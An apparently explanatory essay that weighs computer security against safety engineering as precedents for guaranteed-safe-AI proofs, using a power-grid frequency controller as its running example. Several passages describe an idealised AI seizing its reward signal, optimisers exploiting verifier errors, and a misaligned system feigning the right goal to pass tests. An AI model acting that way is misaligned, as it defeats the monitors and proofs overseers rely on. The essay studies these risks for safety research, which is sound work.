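# Security Thinking or Safety Engineering: Which Field's Record Better Predicts How AI Safety Guarantees Will Fare

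## What an AI safety guarantee promises and how it can fail

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical statement that the system will not cause a specified harm, or will cause it with at most a stated probability, as long as a written description of the system's surroundings is correct. AI developers mostly rely on testing instead. Evaluators put questions to a model and count the unsafe answers, and red teams (people whose job is to make the model misbehave) search for worse ones. A test can uncover a fault, but it gives little information about inputs that nobody tried. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of evaluation (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*).

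Some researchers would therefore like AI systems in dangerous jobs to carry guarantees. Two older fields, computer security and safety engineering, have issued guarantees for decades, and only some of them have lasted. In computer security, cryptographers prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. In safety engineering, analysts work out what could go wrong in a reactor or an aircraft, build controls against it and calculate the remaining risk. Either field's record might help predict how AI guarantees will fare, but choosing between them requires knowing what an AI guarantee promises.

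### World model, specification, verifier

In a 2024 paper, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and sixteen co-authors gave the idea a general form, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It uses three components alongside the AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

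Under the paper's definition, a system is guaranteed safe if these components give it a quantitative guarantee and meet three criteria. The specification must encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must show that the AI meets the specification *with respect to the world model*. The world model must cover every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. The last criterion is demanding, and much of the dispute over the proposal is about whether anyone can meet it.

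An appendix puts the definition in symbols. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. If that number is a probability of harm, the finished guarantee reads:

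*If the world model holds, then P(harm) ≤ p.*

Since the world model *m* returns a set of distributions, a cautious verifier checks that the bound holds for the worst of them. But the proof does not cover the case where *m* itself is wrong. The guarantee is model-relative, meaning it holds if *m* is right about everything the specification depends on.

An electricity grid is a convenient example, and *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of an ARIA programme, lists grid balancing among the possible early demonstrations. Supply and demand on a grid must match from second to second. The frequency of the alternating current falls below its nominal value (50 hertz in Europe) when generation is too low and rises above it when generation is too high. Suppose an AI system decides how much each power station produces and when batteries charge and discharge. Its guarantee is that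 the frequency will stay between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz for the next hour, with a probability of failure of at most one in 100,000. The figures are illustrative, but the one-hour limit follows a suggestion by Dalrymple and his co-authors, who would let an operator deploy a system for a fixed period and then switch to a safe mode unless the system passes verification again.

Researchers already have parts of this. *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes earlier work that computes bounds guaranteed to contain every path a power network can take. That work verified a standard thirty-node test network without simplifying its model. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) combines a learned frequency controller with a layer that checks the controller's proposed actions against the physics. National grids have thousands of nodes, so these methods still need to scale up.

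### Levels of world model

Guarantees of this form can rest on very different models. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if its builders succeeded:

| Level | World model | Applied to the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code | A controller trained on past operating records |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A neural network that predicts frequency |
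| 2 | Machine-learned causal models with probabilities, which people can test against models of their own | Learned grid equations that give enough weight to the textbook ones |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities that human experts have audited in full | Equations that grid engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Generator and line models derived from electromagnetism |
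| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | Not available for frequency |

Level 5 cannot be achieved for the grid because in some possible world every power station fails at once. Level 5 suits properties of the software alone, such as a program never issuing a certain command, whatever input it receives. Without a world model, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs, so it cannot check whether those outputs cause physical harm.

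A real grid model would probably mix levels, which the scheme permits, because engineers know the physics of generators well but know much less about when millions of people will use electricity. For human behaviour, the paper recommends nondeterminism, meaning that the model lists possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then check the specification against each one.

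The low levels are weak even when the model predicts well. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, Yu concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that a verifier can analyse formally, and cites research in which the learned abstraction's error can be measured. Such models would help a good deal if the measurements carry over to conditions outside the training data.

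Verifiers are rated on a separate scale from 0 to 10, and the paper calls for level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. At level 9, the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is no higher than the stated number. Levels 6 and 7 provide estimates that converge on the correct value with unlimited computation, so an estimate made after a finite amount of computation may be too low. ARIA's thesis originally called for sound bounds only, but the revised version also allows converging estimates if they incorporate adversarial training.

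### Accurate without being exact

No model of a grid will match it in every detail. Proponents answer with sound overapproximation, which means using a model that allows for everything that can really happen, and possibly more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50. Such a model can be correct without giving the exact temperature.

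A small calculation shows why this is enough for a proof. Suppose demand is 1,000 megawatts, conventional plants supply 800, and a wind farm must supply the rest. Over the next ten minutes the wind farm will produce between 180 and 240 megawatts, though nobody knows this range exactly. A modeller who allows for anything from 150 to 260 has a sound overapproximation. In that model, the grid has a shortfall of at most 50 megawatts or a surplus of at most 60, so a battery that can supply or absorb 60 megawatts covers every case, and the proof carries over to the real grid. A second modeller, who trusts the forecast more, allows for 190 to 230. The worst shortfall is now 10 megawatts and the worst surplus 30, so a 30-megawatt battery passes verification. The proof contains no mistake, but if the wind farm produces 240 megawatts, the surplus is 40, the battery absorbs only 30, and the remaining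 10 push the frequency up.

Caution has drawbacks. The first operator pays for a larger battery than the real range ever requires, and a wide enough model may leave no action that the verifier can approve. In the response's biological example, a rule that blocks any DNA sequence whose proteins could help a virus enter human cells would also block some helpful gene therapies.

Critics object that any proof of this kind applies to a simplified representation and never to the world. The response concedes this but argues that soundness makes up for it. It also argues, as the 2024 paper did, that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least puts them in writing. This is a fair reply, but a narrower problem remains, because "the wind farm stays between 150 and 260 megawatts" is itself an empirical claim, and a proof that assumes the range cannot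 establish it. The 2024 paper also argues that an AI capable of executing complicated plans reliably must live in a world that someone can model accurately. That seems right, but it shows only that accurate models can exist, not that human experts could audit them. The paper also builds doubt about the model into the guarantee, using a simple formula that discounts the result by the model's chance of being wrong at each step.

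### What the grid guarantee assumes

The frequency guarantee would rest on at least five assumptions:

1. Generators, lines and batteries respond as the equations describe, and protective equipment disconnects a plant only under the conditions in the model.
2. Supply and demand change no faster and no further than the model allows. If the model covers the loss of any one large component, two do not fail together.
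3. Sensors report the state of the grid within their stated error, and commands reach the equipment in time.
4. The AI system keeps the grid in the range of conditions for which engineers checked the model.
5. The software and hardware in the control room are the ones the proof describes.

The fourth assumption is easy to overlook. Engineers fit and check a grid model on data from the years when people ran the grid, but a new controller runs it differently. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) makes this point about a related problem, the overheating of power lines after the loss of one component. It explains that a learned controller shifts the grid away from its historical operating points, so a safety estimate from past data can become invalid on deployment. The paper proposes running real checks on a sample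 from the new conditions, which addresses this assumption but not the other four.

Together the five assumptions define the design basis, a term from nuclear engineering for the conditions that engineers designed a system to withstand and showed that it can withstand. An exceedance is an event in which conditions fall outside the design basis, so the guarantee no longer applies. An exceedance does not always cause harm. If two power stations fail together on a mild night, the grid may keep running, but the operator no longer has proof that it will.

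Dalrymple and colleagues expect exceedances, so they propose monitors that compare incoming data with the model's predictions while the system runs, and a trustworthy backup controller that takes over when the two diverge. Switching the AI off is not enough because the grid still needs a controller. In one version of this design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the grid after the AI's next couple of steps, which is much easier than proving that the AI keeps the grid safe. Even so, a monitor can react only to quantities it measures, and the backup needs enough time to work, which may be the tighter limit when a grid fails within seconds.

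### Accidents and opponents

Lightning can violate the second assumption by disabling two lines at once, and so can an intruder who opens two circuit breakers. Engineers usually classify the lightning as a safety problem, since safety concerns unintended harm, and the intruder as a security problem, since security concerns harm that an opponent causes deliberately.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intentional, and illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If the only danger is noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which lets Bob detect almost any accidental change. If Eve deliberately alters the message, the checksum still works as designed but doesn't protect Bob, because Eve can compute a new one to match her altered text. Alice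 then needs a message authentication code, which requires a secret key that Eve does not have.

The literature does not use "safety" and "security" consistently. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety problem, and that some researchers include resistance to deliberate attacks under safety while others treat it separately. Guaranteed safe AI also blurs the line, because its "safety" specifications include the absence of software vulnerabilities and the detection of attempted break-ins at data centres. Distinguishing the two by intent is also difficult when training leads a controller to favour exactly the actions that its world model wrongly rates as safe, as it might. Nobody intended harm in that case, but the failure is not much like a random accident either.

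### Four outcomes

A published guarantee, in either field, can meet one of four outcomes:

- It held.
- The proof or calculation was wrong.
- The specification missed the harm.
- An assumption was exceeded.

The main way to tell these failures apart is to check what stayed true. If the frequency leaves its limits although all five assumptions hold, the proof or the calculation is suspect. If the frequency leaves its limits after an assumption has failed, the case is an exceedance, and the proof may be flawless. If the frequency stays within its limits and people come to harm anyway, the specification missed the harm. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, uses the engineering terms verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). A flawed proof is a failure of verification, while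 a specification that misses the harm is a failure of validation, which further proof will not reveal.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how easily a specification can miss something. Five weeks later, while the investigation was still under way, Dalrymple (2025) suggested in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that AI could help by keeping renewable sources from destabilising the grid's frequency. He gave "never let voltage drop below X level" as an example of a requirement that experts could turn into equations. A 49-member panel published the final report in March 2026. As ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, summarises it, the causes included oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and generators that disconnected. According to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel called the system's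 inability to control overvoltage a "key" factor. A rule against low voltage would not have covered that. Dalrymple was illustrating a method, not proposing a complete specification, so this does not refute him. But losing generators also disturbs the frequency, so voltage matters even to a team that specifies only frequency. Such a team might well have left voltage out of its world model, and would then have suffered an exceedance as well as an incomplete specification.

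It is hard to establish that a guarantee has held when it only limits the probability of failure. Suppose the real chance of failure were one in 10,000 per hour, ten times the guaranteed limit, and the hours were independent. The grid would still get through a year of 8,760 hours without a failure about 42 per cent of the time, so one year without a failure is weak evidence for the stated limit. The older fields are valuable as a guide in large part because they have decades of use behind them.

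The proponents borrow from both fields. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as safety engineering for advanced AI, and Dalrymple's article compares it with nuclear power and aviation. The programme's practical work has meanwhile moved towards security. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that in November 2025 the agency decided AI was advancing too fast for it to keep investing in specialised AI systems. It cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand and turned to its modelling and proof tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now invites proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under stated threat models, and a red team will attack each verified system. It also lists energy grid balancing among the areas where the programme may demonstrate its tools. The programme may therefore issue guarantees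 against both intruders and bad weather, in much the same mathematical form. Do the outcomes of computer security or those of safety engineering better predict how such guarantees will fare?

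## The security mindset and the argument that AI assurance needs it

The case for computer security as the better guide starts with a habit of mind. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how someone could make them fail. His first example is an ant farm that came with a card instead of ants. The buyer wrote an address on the card, and the company mailed the ants there. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. Another example is SmartWater, a liquid that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

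Schneier suspected that this mindset is harder to teach than cryptography, although his essay is partly about a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it. One of Kohno's students had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her surname. She then worked out how a thief could do the same, whereas most owners would just be pleased at how easy it was.

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, argues in Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* that designers should fix anomalies even when they look harmless, because somebody out there is cleverer and more motivated than they are. Companies used to send email from the invented address donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies, along with bounced messages that contained bank statements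 and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have spotted the danger by studying what traffic might reach that address, but Felten prefers his rule, which doesn't require that insight.

### Satan's computer

Thirteen years before Schneier's essay, Ross Anderson and Roger Needham explained in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) why an opponent makes even tiny systems hard to get right. They discussed cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify each other. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding mistakes in well-known ones years after publication. Most programmers deal with what the paper calls Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by bad luck. Protocol designers have to program Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment because an opponent controls the network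 and can change any message on it.

One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's PIN, encrypted, on the card's magnetic strip. The machine decrypted the PIN and compared it with what the customer typed, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money without breaking the encryption. Wear and tear would hardly ever turn one valid account number into another, so a bank worried only about damaged cards would have had little reason to check for this flaw.

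A protocol that Denning and Sacco published in 1982 has a similar gap. Alice wants to share a temporary key with Bob. She signs a message containing the key and the time, then encrypts it so that only Bob can read it. The signed part does not name Bob, so he can remove the outer encryption, re-encrypt the signed part for Charlie and impersonate Alice until the timestamp expires. Martín Abadi noticed this in 1994. Putting the names inside the message fixes the flaw, and it also fixes a 1978 protocol of Needham's own, which Lowe had just broken when the paper came out.

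These cases show that experts can overlook a missing assumption for more than a decade, but such oversights don't account for most real losses. Anderson and Needham report that in banking and utility metering, the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting plain blunders in design and management. The designers of one prepaid electricity meter protected the amount of credit on a token but not the tariff code, so customers could use tokens priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost forever.

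### Ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divided the security mindset into two parts in MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In it, Coral, a security professional, explains her work to Amber, a philanthropist who doesn't see why security differs from fixing bugs.

Coral points out that a program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has about a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being a bad one. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may find one in an afternoon. Amber concludes that the problem is a clever adversary. Coral corrects her, saying that what matters is that something is selecting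 for the rare inputs. The later argument about AI depends heavily on that correction, because selection does not require an adversary.

Coral calls the easier half of the mindset ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, so he hides the file. Then he encrypts it and hides the key, and perhaps encrypts that key as well. These layers add less protection than they seem to, because an attacker who can read the disk directly can probably read all the keys the same way.

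The deeper skill is to treat a system's security as an argument and make that argument rest on fewer assumptions. For example, a designer can store only a one-way hash of each password instead of relying on the assumption that nobody can read the password file. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. At login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file learns no password directly. The designer still hides the file in case the hash function has a flaw. The designer also adds a random string called a salt to each password before hashing, so that a thief cannot use a ready-made table of hashes of common passwords.

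To practise this, Coral advises writing down the assumptions as neutral facts. She would replace "Nobody can guess the password", which only restates the hope, with two claims: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (roughly, it is one of 2⁵⁰ equally likely possibilities), and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The second claim rests on three others: the system makes each connection wait a second between guesses, the attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. These limit him to about 780 billion guesses, which is under a trillion. If both claims are true, his chance of success is below one in 1,000.

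Written out like this, the argument has a weak point, because the one-second wait applies only to someone who guesses through the login page. A thief with a copy of the hashed file can guess on his own machines, and at, say, a billion guesses a second, he could try all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in 13 days. Hashing removes one assumption but makes the argument depend more on another, that passwords are hard to guess. Coral would accept this, since she says that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

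The method also applies to the wind farm in the grid example, which had to supply 200 megawatts. The cautious modeller allowed for any output from 150 to 260 megawatts, so the worst case was a surplus of 60 megawatts, and a 60-megawatt battery was enough. If the farm's turbines can produce at most 300 megawatts, a designer could ignore the forecast and allow for any output from zero to 300. The worst case is then a shortfall of 200 megawatts, so the battery has to be more than three times as large. The proof no longer depends on knowledge of the weather, but the larger battery may not be worth the money.

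Yudkowsky's own example is an AI system that might improve itself overnight while nobody is watching. A colleague thought such rapid improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the design shouldn't depend on that guess, and that the system should measure its own improvement and, if it exceeds a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked it. For the same reason, he would have operators approve each new capability before it is used, instead of relying on them to press a stop button in time.

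### Systems with no established practice

Most programmers can get by without the deeper skill because they can look up its results, such as the standard practice of salting a hash. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber has invested in a company that plans to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries, using machine learning to set prices. Nobody has secured such a system before, so its builders would have to find the weak assumptions themselves, before an attacker does.

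Coral doubts that they can. She thinks the deeper skill is rare and distinct from general intelligence. She also thinks an outside adviser would lose every argument about cost and delay, so someone with the skill must be at least a co-founder. She expects security to add two years or 50 per cent to the development time, whichever is less, and calls even that very optimistic.

The evidence for this part is thin, since the company is fictional and Coral's figures are guesses. One commenter on the dialogue describes a medical equipment maker that promoted an ordinary developer to head of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real experts. Another commenter suggests putting the drones in a sandbox and paying people to break them. A third replies that companies often refuse to pay for bugs that managers consider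 far-fetched. Coral's claim that designers must build every exposed part robustly also looks too strong. Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments, relies mainly on the layer that keeps the compartments apart, so a flaw in one program need not compromise the rest. This design is arguably a good example of the deeper skill, and it leaves designers fewer parts to make robust.

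An AI guarantee is only partly new in Coral's sense. The proof tools have a long history; *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of AI safety research, traces the formal verification of AI systems back to the verification of ordinary software and hardware. Grid engineers also have decades of experience with generator models. The new part is a world model that must stay accurate while a capable AI system chooses the actions, and the lack of established practice for this is a real handicap.

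### The argument for AI, premise by premise

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, extends this reasoning from hackers to AI systems. Combined with the two dialogues, it yields an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Guarantees fail at assumptions that nobody has examined.
2. A capable optimiser reaches situations that its designers did not consider.
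3. In doing so it strains the assumptions as an attacker would, even without malice.
4. Assurance should therefore assume the worst case.

**Guarantees fail at unexamined assumptions.** This is an empirical claim about the past, which Arbital illustrates with an imaginary program that performs a dangerous action only if it receives a secret 20-character password. The builder proves mathematically that the program replies only "Yep" or "Nope", and says "Yep" only to the right password. He then puts the machine in a fortress. A cryptographer still finds the password by timing the replies. The program compares the guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject. If the password contains only lower-case letters, it has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values, but an attacker who can confirm one letter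 at a time needs at most 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out the timing noise.

The builder's theorem is true, but his model of the program did not include timing, and he assumed without noticing that outsiders learn only the reply's content. The flaw is realistic, since researchers demonstrated a more complicated timing attack on real web servers in 2003. But the premise is too broad if it means that guarantees fail *only* in this way. Proofs can contain errors, and designers can protect the wrong thing, as the electricity meter shows. How often each of these happens is documented.

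**A capable optimiser reaches situations that its designers did not consider.** This premise is empirical too, but Arbital supports it with deductions about idealised systems. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical design for a general intelligence, maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that programmers would train the system by controlling the signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of it. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI system rewarded for compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Such a system could earn much more reward by setting up devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key, since data that looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing.

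Both deductions seem right for a perfect maximiser, but no such system exists, and AIXI cannot even run on a computer. Researchers have caught trained systems exploiting loopholes in their instructions, but experiments are needed to find out how often and how cleverly they do it.

**An optimiser strains a safety guarantee's assumptions as an attacker would.** Part of this is logic. Suppose a grid controller looks for the cheapest plan that its world model rates as safe, and the model wrongly passes a few plans that keep too little power in reserve. Because reserve costs money, those plans will tend to be among the cheapest, so the controller will tend to pick them without being designed to defeat the model. How far the model's errors line up with what the optimiser is looking for is an empirical question. If they don't line up at all, the controller will pick the wrongly passed plans only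 as often as it would by chance.

A critic commenting on Arbital's page thinks it conflates two worries. In the first, people optimise a system for some target and dislike the result, as with Schmidhuber's compressor. In the second, they train a system for one target and it ends up pursuing another. The critic accepts that both are problems but says the page gives no argument that the second is like working against an intelligent adversary. The reply is that a sufficiently advanced system with the wrong target may deliberately behave as though it had the right one, so passing its tests would prove little. Such a system would be very like an adversary, but it is a further empirical assumption that such systems will arise.

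**Assurance should therefore assume the worst case.** This conclusion depends on the facts, but also on how bad failure would be and how much other work the extra caution would displace. The same critic objects on these grounds. He thinks many approaches to controlling AI would fail for mundane reasons, such as making systems a hundred times as expensive to run. Working on worst cases takes effort away from those problems, so he would first find approaches that could work at all and apply the security mindset later. He guesses that early cryptographers would have done well to work in the same order.

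"Worst case" also needs a boundary. Arbital borrows notation from logic to explain why security is harder than engineering. An engineer has to find one design that works. A security designer has to find one design for which every possible attack fails:

*Engineering: ∃ design such that it works.*

*Security: ∃ design such that, ∀ attacks, it holds.*

Arbital offers this as a metaphor, and the contrast is less sharp than it looks, since a bridge must also stand under every load in its design basis. The two fields differ mainly in how wide a range of conditions a design must withstand. A cautious verifier already checks the worst behaviour that the world model allows. According to the security argument, designers should also distrust the limits of that model, but they always have to accept some assumptions. Even Anderson and Needham, who let their opponent rewrite any message, assume in most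 of their examples that he cannot break the encryption.

People who accept the conclusion disagree about what to build. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues for distrust throughout. The paper compares alignment, or training a model to have the intended aims, to education, and points out that no country protects its nuclear warheads merely by educating the guards. Since nobody can tell real alignment from pretence, the paper would rely on limits such as permission controls, which work regardless of what happens inside the model. Arbital treats such limits as a backup. It considers them unable to secure a system much cleverer than its makers, so it holds that the first line of defence must be an AI that does not want to cause harm. The paper's advice is easier to follow for today's systems, because engineers can check what a model is permitted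 to do far more easily than they can check its motives.

### Whether machine learning resembles security

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that nobody has shown that intuitions from computer security predict anything about machine learning. He argued that most fields are not like security, and that if the mindset worked well elsewhere, more people would already have adopted it. Machine learning has strange results that analogies with other fields tend to obscure. As an example of a bad prediction, Pope cited Yudkowsky's assumption that generative adversarial networks, a method for training image generators, could not have worked on the first try. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked within a day.

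The stronger part of his objection is that AI training has no opponent. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks on a computer system will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it, but the training process will not adapt to defeat a method that produces a well-behaved AI system 99 per cent of the time. Pope compared training to raising children, where it would be very odd for a parent to try to secure a child against every conceivable input. He also doubted that AI researchers could learn from broken schemes as cryptographers do, because everyone can see when a cipher has been broken, while experts often cannot agree on whether an alignment proposal has been.

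Pope acknowledged that models can face adversaries after training. Users try to trick deployed models, and a misaligned AI system, if someone built one, would also be an adversary.

One reader answered that the dividing line is whether the system "thinks back". Ordinary software does nothing about the safeguards around it, but an AI system capable enough to reason about its own safeguards is like a burglar studying a lock. A method that worked on systems that never considered it might stop working on one that does. Pope replied that the laws governing training do not think back, and the reader agreed. They still disagreed about how easily training produces a system that does. The reader believed that most combinations of training data and objective would fail to produce the intended result, so choosing them well already takes a security mindset. Pope pointed to progress in getting models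 to generalise as intended.

Pope's point about training is helpful but incomplete when applied to guarantees. A verifier faces no opponent when it checks one finished controller that was trained without reference to it. But if developers adjust the controller after each rejection and resubmit it until something passes, they select for controllers that pass, including any that pass by mistake. The verifier's errors then no longer occur at random, even though nobody in the process thinks back in the reader's sense.

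### The fraud objection

Someone who had worked at a fraud-prevention consultancy raised a different challenge in a comment on Yudkowsky's second dialogue. He wrote that banks and card companies know thieves have most people's card details. They reimburse the victims, accept a steady loss and decline to buy the elaborate protection that security experts recommend. Losses a hundred times larger would ruin them, but he thought that unlikely. He argued that if the experts were right, the financial system should be about to collapse.

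Anderson's research partly supports him. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* surveyed how retail banking systems broke down and found that most frauds came from implementation errors and poor management, with few technical attacks on the cryptography. A bank could have cut its losses substantially through better procedures. Yet Anderson concluded that the designers had the wrong threat model, meaning they had misjudged what attackers would do. The deeper skill is supposed to catch this kind of unexamined assumption. Losses can also be large. Anderson and Needham put the cost of attacks on satellite television at hundreds of millions of pounds. Banks also have reasons to keep quiet about fraud, so the public record may understate it.

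Another commenter replied that many small holes should make a company less sure that its losses will stay small. That seems fair, but Yudkowsky's dialogue contains a better answer. Coral concedes that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for software that cannot destroy anything important. She asks whether the drones carry only a little cash, whether the company could reimburse every customer for a bad day's losses, and whether it checks its accounts against paper receipts each evening. If Amber had said yes, ordinary precautions might have been enough.

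Card fraud meets those conditions, because each theft is limited, the bank notices it within weeks and money can fully compensate the customer. An AI system that approves small refunds could meet them too. A grid controller meets them only in part, since operators can restore power after a blackout but cannot reverse any deaths it causes. The most dangerous uses that proponents of guaranteed safe AI have in mind, such as screening DNA orders for pathogens, may not meet them at all. The fraud record is therefore good evidence that firms can tolerate imperfect security where losses are limited and reversible, but it provides little evidence about other cases.

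### Whether the mindset belongs to security

Some practitioners doubt that the mindset is special to security. In the comments on Felten's post, one engineer says anyone who works with many concurrent processes knows that chance, given a few billion events, is more devious than any human adversary. He models failures as deliberate attacks even when there is no attacker, because he finds this works best. Another commenter replies with a case where guarding against chance differs from guarding against an attacker. Some file formats use a random 32-byte string to mark where an attachment begins and ends. A programmer may reasonably skip checking whether the string also appears inside the attachment, since by chance it never will. But if the program derives the string from the machine's identity, the time and a counter, an attacker may be able to predict it and put a copy inside the attachment.

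Anderson defined security engineering broadly. His *Curriculum Vitae* describes it as keeping systems dependable "in the face of malice, error or mischance", and the last two don't require an opponent.

Recent AI research divides along similar lines. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) recommends that alignment researchers borrow layered defences, red teaming, shared catalogues of known attacks and zero trust, the rule that a system must keep verifying every user and component. By Yudkowsky's standard, most of this list is ordinary paranoia, though zero trust comes closer to the deeper skill because it removes the assumption that insiders are harmless. Lin and colleagues separate the fields, assigning adversarial modelling and cryptographic defences to security, and robustness testing and ethical alignment to safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* draws a less sharp line, and includes resistance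 to malicious attacks among the goals that AI safety shares with traditional safety engineering.

Security thinking and safety engineering may be hard to combine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to show that a system is acceptably safe, have historically been separate from security cases despite efforts to integrate them. The paper also finds that some AI researchers use the safety literature in ways that would surprise safety engineers. Examples include the proposal for a "national security safety case" and the use of risk cases, which Britain's Ministry of Defence had already reviewed and rejected.

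## Hazard analysis, control structures and the argument that AI assurance needs them

A safety engineer starts from the harm she wants to prevent and works back to its causes, whether or not anyone intends them. This raises a concern about AI guarantees that doesn't depend on clever opponents. A proof about a controller covers only the controller, while many accidents arise from how it interacts with the people, machines and organisations around it. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, made this argument about software long before anyone applied it to AI, and much of it is a criticism of her own field's older tools.

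### Fault trees and their assumptions

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces two of those tools to military projects and the Apollo programme. In the first, the fault tree, the analyst writes an accident at the top and works backwards through its causes, joining them with "and" if the accident needs all of them and with "or" if one is enough. For example, the frequency on a small grid leaves its limits if a large power station disconnects and both batteries fail to respond. If the station disconnects once a year and each battery fails on one occasion in 100, both fail together on one in 10,000, so the analyst expects one such accident in 10,000 years.

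Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the components instead. Engineers list each one, the ways it can fail and what each failure would do to the rest of the system. Probabilistic risk assessment then uses the probabilities of the events that lead to accidents to calculate how often accidents will happen.

The figure of 10,000 years depends on the batteries failing independently. Suppose that one battery failure in ten comes from a bug in control software that both batteries share. Both would then fail on about one occasion in 925, making the accident almost eleven times as likely. Leveson, in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, lists independence among the assumptions that no longer hold in systems full of software. An analyst who knows about the shared software can correct for this by adding it to the fault tree. Her other objection, that some accidents happen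 although nothing has failed, is harder to answer.

One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw. Its software blocked the thrust reversers in flight so that pilots could not turn them on by mistake. Hydroplaning and other factors kept the software from detecting the landing, so the reversers stayed locked and the plane ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. In another example, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. In both cases the software did what its designers had specified, so a list of component failures would not have included its behavior.

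Failure rates are also harder to calculate for software than for hardware. Heidy Khlaaf, who works on the assurance of safety-critical software, explains why in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a report for the security firm Trail of Bits. Hardware parts fail at random, so engineers can measure how often a relay breaks. Software failures are systematic, because a bug appears whenever its conditions occur and stays until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf thinks the problem is worse for machine-learning models, because their designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns.

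Leveson strongly criticizes probabilistic risk assessment. She cites two evaluations, from the 1980s and 2002, in which the results varied by three to four orders of magnitude. With that much variation, the grid's one in 100,000 could have been one in 100. She adds that every accident she has seen had a risk assessment showing that it could not happen. This claim is much weaker evidence, since someone who studies accidents sees the assessments that were wrong and misses the ones that were right.

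### Safety as a control problem

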